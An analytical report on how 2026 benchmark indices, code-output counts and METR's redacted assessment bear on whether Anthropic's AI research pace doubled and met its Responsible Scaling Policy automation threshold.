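The illustration assumes that a point above 160 represents as much progress as a point at 140. Otherwise, a rise from 14 to 28 points a year might not mean that the pace of progress doubled. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) warns that looking for speedups in benchmark scores means little unless the scores have natural units, which most do not. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that this warning applies to every existing measure of AI capability, including the ECI.

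Benchmarks usually show which of two models is better. If one student gets six answers right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be strange to say 50% better. The ECI's formula uses an S-shaped curve to convert percentages into distances, so that an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equals one from 73% to 88%. This is a convention, and the index also relies on the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Lewis compares the result to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of how psychologists define the scale.

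Lewis also suspects that changes in the benchmarks explain some of the 2024 speedup. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models well. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. The scale may therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best. WeirdML, which showed no speedup, has a shallow slope.

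METR's time horizons may not provide independent support. Lewis points out that METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and that the trend bends near the point where models move from the first set to the second. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, since the new benchmarks could be steeper while the index still measured the models correctly.

There are some good replies to the general objection. The choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, as Lewis accepts. Ho and colleagues got almost the same fit when they replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. A smooth distortion of the scale also can't create a sudden bend. An abrupt change in the scale at some level of capability could, but then each company's trend should bend when its models reach that level. If a new method sped up progress, each trend should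 bend when the company adopts the method. Companies reach a given level at different times, so with enough data one could distinguish the two causes.

We can compare how long two companies took to cover the same part of the scale even if points on different parts of it represent different amounts of progress. OpenAI went from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in 133 days. Anthropic went from 155.0 with Opus 4.6 to 162.5 with Fable 5 in 124 days, so it was only slightly faster. This kind of comparison can reveal that one company is pulling away from the others, but not that they are all speeding up together.

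The index can still help detect acceleration despite this objection, but the objection undermines precise estimates of how many times faster progress has become. An automation threshold that requires progress to double is therefore much harder to apply than one that requires a clear break in the trend, because only the first depends on how much progress a point represents.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, and Todd's favourite measure is revenue, which has clear units. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's own growth rate had changed. Revenue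 also depends on customers adopting released models, which makes it an even later sign of faster research.

### The November models

The highest public score on the index rose sharply in autumn 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts it at 174. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached that score when it was released on 9 November, and Hong names it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

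A direct comparison puts 174 about six points above the September trend and just above the 90% range. It is also very close to 173.7, the illustration's figure for a pace that doubled in June.

However, the scale has changed since September. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Epoch AI's newsletter listed it at 169 by 11 November. Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds results, and it now estimates uncertainty with a different statistical method from the one used for the September trend. If the revision raised Fable 5.2 by the same three points, its score on the older scale would be about 171. That is roughly three points, or two and a half months, ahead of the trend and within the range that Epoch AI expected without acceleration.

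The public index can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026 until Epoch AI refits the trend on the new scale and several more models come out. METR published its assessment of Anthropic, based on internal data, a few days before Fable 5.2 came out.

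## Summer 2026: inferring researcher uplift from the amount of code written

Software companies record every change to their code, so they can measure how much code their staff produce each day without waiting for a new model or asking anyone's opinion. In early June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. In July, Kwa used this figure to estimate that researcher uplift at the company was probably above 2x.

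### What Anthropic counted

The measure is lines of code merged, or added to the company's shared code, per person per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic published before the second quarter had ended, and Kwa's simple extrapolation puts the figure above 10 times by the end of June.

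Anthropic's post gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one sentence and 2024 in another. Using 2024 instead of 2021–2024 makes little difference because output was flat in those years. If Anthropic included 2025, output rose more than eightfold from its 2021–2024 level. The post also describes the increase as that of the "typical engineer", but Kwa takes the figure to be a mean, calculated by dividing all merged code by the number of active contributors.

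Software other than Claude generated some of these lines automatically. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May to Claude. The rest could be as much as 1.6 times what each person used to produce in total (20% of 8x), which would be odd if people now write little code by hand. Anthropic explains that the rest includes files generated this way, and that its tracking misses some of Claude's code.

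The count is also an imperfect measure of AI R&D. It covers code merged for production, including code for Anthropic's commercial products, and probably misses many scripts that researchers write for one experiment and then discard. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa's simplest model uses the Cobb-Douglas function and assumes that coding originally took half of working time. If AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83x.

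This version of the model fixes how well code can stand in for other research work. Kwa relaxes that assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine. The simple model corresponds to σ = 1. For other values, with half of the original time spent on coding, the equations are

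U = [½·g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is researcher uplift, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and M is the growth in code output. Only M is known. For σ = 2 the first equation reduces to U = (g + 1)/2, and setting M to 8 in the second gives g = 4.83 and U = 2.91.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
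| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. If code is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding once they have enough code. They could then have produced eight times as much only if AI made coding enormously faster, which also freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and the extra coding time accounts for part of the eightfold rise, so AI must have sped up coding by much less.

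Suppose instead that the other work is a strict bottleneck, so that each unit of it needs a fixed amount of code and any further code is useless. Even if coding took no time, researchers would only free up the half of their time they used to spend on it. They could then do twice as much other work, which would need twice as much code. Code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck within the model. Kwa also considers an elasticity of substitution below 0.5 implausible, because it would require a coding speedup above 23x and researchers who spend less than 17% of their time on code.

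This argument depends on researchers writing code only when it is the best use of their time. Someone confident that other work is the bottleneck could accept the same equations and conclude that most of the new code is unnecessary. The data on code volume can't show which conclusion is right.

The estimates also agree across values of σ partly by luck. Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure was 8. The next table applies the same equations to the earlier quarters and to a 28-fold rise in code output, at which the simple model gives an uplift of 5.3x. By Greenblatt's rule, that uplift would double the overall pace of progress.

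| Code output | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5x (late 2025) | 1.7x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 5.8x (early 2026) | 2.5x | 2.4x | 2.3x |
| 8x (second quarter of 2026) | 2.7x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 28x (hypothetical) | 3.5x | 5.3x | 8.0x |

At 28x, the equations allow anything from 3.5x to 8x, so the estimate would be least certain just when a company needed to know whether its pace had doubled. At that level, researchers would spend about 6% of their time coding if σ were 0.5 and about 94% if it were 2, so even a rough record of how they spent their time would narrow the range a great deal. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure this.

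### When AI helps less with the code that matters

So far the model treats all code alike. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa therefore splits coding into two kinds and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. In the model, the two kinds are also hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

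If low-stakes and high-stakes code each originally took half of coding time, an eightfold rise in lines implies speedups of 22.6x and 2.8x respectively. Researchers then spend about three quarters of their coding time on high-stakes code, which makes up only a quarter of the lines. Uplift is only 2.49x because most of the additional lines are low-stakes code, which is less valuable.

Kwa thinks low-stakes code plausibly took 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, which gives uplifts of 2.66x to 2.33x, respectively. These estimates depend more on the elasticity than the earlier ones did. If the share was 30%, varying the elasticity between 0.5 and 2 changes the uplift by about 17% in either direction. Kwa's overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

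### Why the true figure could be lower

In the simple model, uplift is the square root of code output, so it falls below 2x if the eightfold rise overstates the growth in useful code by more than a factor of two. Several things could contribute to an overstatement that large.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. METR's 2025 trial offers some evidence of this. Ten of the developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses a central value of 1.83 but calls it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives a 4.4x rise, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

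The trial also shows how a line count can mislead. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task, which is about 1.5 times as many lines per hour. Judged by lines of code alone, the developers would have seemed more productive with AI even though it slowed them down.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by more than about 2x. AI already wrote most of the company's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5x the baseline, and anecdotally the later models are not much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x should therefore be code that does something new. Even if all the growth up to late 2025 had been padding, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would imply an uplift of 1.8x. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated if researchers work so fast that they stop reading it. This worry is realistic because Anthropic reported in June that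 human review had become a bottleneck.

Concise new code can also contribute little. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. These are what METR's surveys call Cadillac tasks. Redwood Research made a similar argument about AI's share of code, guessing that even if AI wrote 90% of it, engineers' productivity would rise by less than 2x because so much of the code would have very low value. A reader objected that developers at good organisations answer for the quality of what they commit. That accountability guards against sloppy code, but a well-written tool that nobody needs would still pass review.

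The model already accounts for some of this, since each additional line is worth less when other work has not kept up. Kwa also derives a minimum value for such code. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a marginal task, an hour spent on it produces what would take 25 hours by hand. A sensible researcher would spend that hour only if the result were worth at least one hour of core coding, so each of those 25 hours of manual work is worth at least 4% as much as an hour of core coding.

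That lower bound no longer holds if people write code for other reasons, such as enjoyment, convenience or company policy. Kwa thinks writing code may have become more fun, and expects the resulting distortion to grow as AI gets better. Wordiness, by contrast, should act more like a constant factor.

### Who is writing the additional code

Anthropic counts anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If sales staff start making small changes with Claude's help, they add to the number of contributors and pull the average down, so the rise among researchers would be larger than 8x. The average would go up if occasional contributors stopped coding, which Kwa considers possible but unlikely. It would be a bigger problem if the growth were concentrated in jobs outside research, because research would then have sped up less than the growth in code suggests.

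A mean can also hide large differences between people. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median user of Cursor generates about 700 lines of code a week with it, while a user at the 90th percentile generates close to 9,000. Suppose one in ten contributors at Anthropic writes 44 times as much code as before and the rest write four times as much. The mean increase is 8x, and its square root is 2.8x, but taking the square root for each person and then averaging gives 2.5x. If one in ten writes 71 times as much and the rest write the same amount as before, the mean is still 8x, but average uplift is 1.7x.

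Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa includes in the note, accepts that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa changed position too much because of one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of 1.6x under the square-root rule. Rush also takes the question of who counts as a contributor more seriously than Kwa does, and expects that early on "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully".

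Rush's discounts are reasonable, and nothing Anthropic has published rules them out. But Kwa's main estimates assume that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job, and any help there can offset the discounts. If AI makes that other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. With Rush's figure for useful code, AI would have to make other work 1.6 times as fast to bring uplift back to 2x.

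The same calculation can be used to check Anthropic's staff survey. In March, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output, when the company's code output was about 5.8 times the baseline. Even if every line was useful, the simple model gives 4x only if AI also made all the other work about 2.8 times as fast. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgement, so the code figures suggest a lower uplift than the survey did. They fit better with the company's official estimate that its overall pace was well under double, since faster researchers raise that pace by less than their own uplift.

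### Code output as an early sign

Counting code takes almost no effort, and a company can do it every day. The count can also give early warning, because it can rise before any model benefits from the additional work. Anthropic's count began to climb in 2025 and had reached 2.5x by the end of the year. METR later estimated that the company's progress had sped up only shortly before then. However, outsiders did not see the series until June 2026. An analyst who saw the 2.5x figure at the time would have inferred an uplift of about 1.6x, which by Greenblatt's rule raises the overall pace of progress to just 1.2x. The 8x figure gives an overall pace of about 1.5x, so the usual conversion would not have predicted the doubling that METR found.

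The uplift estimate also depends on whether one counts pull requests or lines of code. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, published in January 2026, reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as they adopted Claude Code. If that covers roughly the same period as the 2.5x rise in lines, the average pull request became about 1.5 times as long. The square-root rule would give an uplift of 1.3x from pull requests and 1.6x from lines.

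The autumn figures are even harder to use. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged around 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September. This twelvefold rise isn't comparable to the earlier eightfold one, because the new figures count changes of any size, across the whole company, without adjusting for the number of staff. Multiplying the two rises is therefore not a reliable way to reach an estimate of 96 times the baseline and an uplift of nearly 10x.

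The definition of a change also shifted partway through. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, in which change requests from a new review system called Antique first appear in late May and almost completely replace pull requests by mid-July. If people or agents divide their work differently in the new system, the count changes even if the amount of work doesn't. The chart peaks at 30,401 merges on 9 September, compared with about 17,000 per day earlier that month. Anthropic's headline figure therefore seems to compare an average for May with a near-record day. If we use 17,000 instead, the rise is about sevenfold, which is still very fast.

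Infrastructure also affects these numbers. Anthropic wrote in October that its bottleneck was no longer coding but the systems for storing, building and testing code. It called the latent demand for merging code "practically infinite". If so, a better system for merging code raises the count even if the models stay the same, and a slow one can hide an improvement in the models. Much of the demand may also be for code that was not worth merging when merging took more effort.

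More fundamentally, code is an intermediate product. A research team can write code for ten times as many experiments and still wait for chips to run them, or run them all and learn little. The economist DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, sees few signs so far that the large increase in AI-written code has helped businesses produce better software. Research code could be different, but to find out, a company would have to track which experiments and training improvements result from it.

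A count can also become a worse measure once people care about it. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which makes its series more credible than one from a company that does. But employees can compete even without official rewards. The Information describes a leaderboard, created by an employee, of who used the most AI tokens (the units of text that models process). Anthropic also has mixed incentives. It sells coding agents, so a large number is good publicity, but if a rise in code output triggered costly safeguards, it would have a reason to prefer a smaller one. Agents that write most of the code could easily raise or lower the count by splitting or combining changes.

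Anthropic could resolve some of the uncertainty with data it already has. It could publish the median alongside the mean and separate research code from product code. To estimate wordiness, it could have a model strip samples of old and new code down to what their functions require, then compare how much of each remains. It could also check how much of the new code is still in use a month later. None of this would measure research progress directly, but it would make a sudden rise in the count much easier to interpret.

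## April to November 2026: Anthropic's estimates, its threshold and an outside assessment

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff surveys, benchmark scores and code counts all showed increases, and the company had to decide whether its automation threshold had been met. From April to August the company maintained that its pace of progress had not doubled. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, five days after METR published the results of eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data.

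### What the threshold requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to reach the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or there is "dramatic acceleration". For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest pace it has seen over an extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

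An extended period means at least three model generations, so one unusually good release can't raise the baseline. Anthropic itself determines whether the pace has doubled, and the policy doesn't specify how long the doubled pace must last or how confident the company must be in it.

A footnote gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81x. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling the speed of research with experiment compute fixed requires a researcher uplift of about 7.4x. Greenblatt attributes more of normal progress to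 algorithms and therefore estimates a lower uplift, 5.3x, for a doubled pace.

The February version of the policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition on 2 April and called the change minor. The July version explicitly separates the two, because doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

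The two readings imply very different dates. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4x in March, so under the productivity reading the company would have struggled to deny that it had met the threshold in the spring.

For this level of automation, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all critical AI development that AI would check for problems, regular alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review. Some of these plans come from its safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic recommends further measures for the whole industry, including enough security that even top-tier states would be unlikely to gain dangerous capabilities by stealing a model. It does not promise to meet those recommendations if its competitors don't.

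### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its first estimate under the clarified definition in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The company judged itself well short of a doubling. It had interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify and concluded that the AI available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because it could not reveal what the improvements were.

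The interviews concerned work done with earlier and weaker models, so even if they were completely reliable, they could not show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors. That speedup mattered more for a threshold that includes expected progress.

SiliconANGLE reported that by August Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the released model Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than the best Mythos model, and Anthropic reported signs that AI was accelerating research. In the report's public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

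METR read a private version of the same report, which put the acceleration closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private version also included figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, from which METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x.

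The difference between 1.97x and 2x is far too small to measure. A company whose pace has doubled makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. At 1.97x, it falls short of that by about 11 days of progress at its earlier pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In Anthropic's defence, the public wording was accurate if its central estimate was right, and it had other reasons to think the real figure was lower. But someone who read only the public version could easily have pictured an acceleration of 1.3x or 1.5x. They would not have learned that Anthropic considered a doubling plausible, which was the most useful thing it could have told them because the threshold was exactly 2x.

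On 5 November, the evaluator METR published its review of the August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called the company's early warning threshold, apparently the one for acceleration. A threshold is useful as a warning only if a company can cross it while the danger is still low, so evidence of low risk does not show that the company is below it.

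In May, METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators. The review shows that by August Anthropic was tracking at least one, but the public could not see how close it was to 2x.

Anthropic's later public figures did not reveal this either. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5x, and that the one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x. "At least 1.5x" is consistent with a private estimate of nearly 2x, but readers would not have guessed so high a figure from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more alarmed than these estimates would suggest. In September, as Brinsa recounts, he argued that AI was increasingly building its own next generation and called on the industry to slow down.

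### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and did roughly half a person-year of work. METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

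METR interviewed about 15 staff and saw much more data than any outsider had before. Anthropic provided metrics on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, along with the computing power used in each area and benchmark scores for internal models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI sped up research and its forecasts of a future model's results. METR could therefore compare the improvement in the models with the growth in staff and compute, which outside analysts of benchmark scores can't do.

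Anthropic could turn down METR's individual requests, although Brinsa writes that it shared more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for the models that mattered most.

For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was about to release, METR (2026) ran some tests of its own. It had access to the model for ten working days and could see the model's reasoning. In one test, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. But even this evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

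One researcher also told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, their workplace chat, and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls seem to be the source of the reports of a 12x uplift. They have all the weaknesses of Anthropic's earlier surveys and also lacked a proper questionnaire.

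### The change in the AECI trend

The main public measurement in METR's assessment uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models Anthropic never released.

METR measured how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026) gives the later rate in METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

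METR's baseline covers 19 months, from March 2024 to October 2025. Several accounts of the assessment get this wrong. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but a year earlier was November 2025, when the faster period had already begun. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025.

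The choice of baseline affects how the result compares with the threshold. Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The policy, however, requires a comparison with the fastest extended period. If Anthropic's best three generations without much help from AI had improved 10% faster than the average over METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9x would fall to about 1.7x.

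The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the scale, and these assumptions matter more. A rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark could reflect a small improvement if the tasks in between are of nearly equal difficulty, or a large one if they are far apart, so the analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

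METR's range suggests how much the doubts about the scale of capability indices could matter. All the estimates are above 1, so they all indicate acceleration, but at the low end there is almost none.

The estimate also fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case for a doubling at Anthropic. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which could distort a comparison that includes them but would leave the case for a doubling mostly intact.

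The table converts these figures into months of earlier progress that Anthropic would have made in one year.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Earlier progress made in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9x | 23 months |
| 95% interval of that analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x | 18 to 34 months |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 17 months |
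| METR's overall judgement | About 2x | 24 months |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3x to 3x | 16 to 36 months |

METR's overall judgement draws on the private evidence as well as AECI. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the baseline rate. METR's final range is hardly narrower than the one from the benchmark analyses alone, so the private evidence seems to have made the team more confident that progress had sped up, but hardly more certain by how much.

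### Why the unreleased models mattered

Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that the company made one large jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept improving at its old rate. Such a jump could come from an unusually large training run and would not suggest further acceleration.

In the six months after a jump, models would gain about 8 AECI points if they had returned to the earlier slope and about 14 or 15 if they were on the new one. By October there were few public models to compare, but the unreleased ones added several more data points, which continued along the steeper line. According to Mowshowitz, including the latest of them raised the estimate from the 1.7x in the Haiku system card to 1.9x.

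METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which places it on the same timeline as the public models. This is probably the best date for studying acceleration, because the model can then start to help with most of the company's research.

The additional points are not all independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, had the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. They may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, in which case they add little evidence that the trend continued.

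dprkay also had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. When dprkay started the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, it came out at 1.69x. On this view METR is right that there was more than a jump, but the lasting acceleration for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5x and reached 2x only recently.

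Another of the redrawn graphs shows how much the estimated rate of progress depends on which models the analyst includes. Recent Opus models on their own gained 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models gained 27 to 29. This difference can't last long, because the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that part of the Opus gain came from training on the outputs of Mythos models. An analyst who included only Opus models would mistake this catching up for faster research.

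These are one reader's fits to a graph with large error bars, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise. They are still useful because a jump with a slope of 1.6x and a steady slope of 1.9x describe nearly the same data but have different implications for the threshold. Anthropic's average pace over the year had roughly doubled if the jump counts as progress, but if the jump was a one-off, the pace Anthropic could expect to continue was still well below double.

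### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR could also state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

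The redactions can look odd. In one interview that dprkay quotes from the assessment, a researcher gives a "favored interpretation" of the speedup, but all that remains of it is a note that Anthropic had redacted a factor other than AI.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. In a post on X that Brinsa describes, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of the assessment but admitted that the redactions would make it harder for outsiders to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed public account of what speeds up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement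 "much more than would be ideal".

A company could reduce this problem without publishing its methods. Mowshowitz, for example, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Showing the same private data to more than one group of evaluators would also reveal whether the interpretation of the data depended on METR's views.

For now, people outside Anthropic have AECI slopes that are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR's assessment that the rest of the evidence supports about 2x. That assessment deserves considerable weight because METR was unpaid, controlled its own methods and conclusions, and published criticism of Anthropic on the same day. But outsiders cannot redo the analysis, though they could redo METR's task tests or its trials with developers.

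The restriction to well-specified tasks would remain even if Anthropic had redacted nothing. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is uncertain how well the findings apply to more complex work. The threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities", which presumably include choosing good research questions and noticing misleading results. If models are improving more slowly at these, their aggregate capabilities are improving more slowly than METR estimated. These abilities probably also matter a great deal for whether AI can keep accelerating research.

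### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and US law requires companies in that position to disclose important risks to investors. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's two publications came out on 5 November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

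Cotra had already concluded, from the policy and METR's public report, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The argument rests on METR's best guess that the pace had doubled and its attribution of most of the acceleration to AI. That attribution is disputed, but the policy only requires that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible.

Anthropic could answer that it has not yet observed a doubling. The main AECI estimate was 1.9x, its interval extends down to 1.5x, and METR's baseline may be slower than the one in the policy. The policy sets no standard of proof, so a company that waits for strong evidence and one that acts on a best guess could both claim to follow it. With measurements this imprecise, they could declare the threshold met many months apart.

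The word "expect" makes the disagreement about current models less important. If the pace is close to double and rising, Anthropic can reach the threshold without establishing the exact current pace. METR's findings supported such an expectation, since METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

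The July policy already contained the word "expect" when Anthropic wrote its August report. The company's private central estimate was then just below 2x, and it was already using a model stronger than any it had released. If it expected its pace to keep rising, it could have declared the threshold met in August. Anthropic had some grounds for waiting, because it thought its central estimate was probably too high and it did not yet have the longer trend from its unreleased models. Still, a forecast that the pace would soon double would have been more useful in August than in November.

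The declaration came 118 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR thought had plausibly crossed the threshold. If METR was right about those models, the declaration gave no advance warning. At double its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 118 days as it previously made in nearly eight months.

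## November 2026: how much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's threshold requires a plausible link between the doubled pace and AI doing research. Capability scores can't show that link, because a given improvement raises them by the same amount whether it came from AI, more chips or a clever training method.

Anthropic's compute spending, staff numbers and training methods changed along with its AI tools during the year METR studied. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With data from one company and about a year of faster progress, an analyst can't statistically separate the effects of these changes. The changes also affect one another. For example, someone who developed a new training method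 may have used AI to test it.

The 2024 speedup probably came from reasoning models rather than from AI's help with research, so the current one may not be due to AI either.

### METR's estimate of 80%

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in autumn 2026, "perhaps ≈80%", though according to Bot Mutiny, METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025, when the faster pace began. The staff surveys are consistent with this, since the uplift heavy users reported in November 2025 was too small to explain a doubling.

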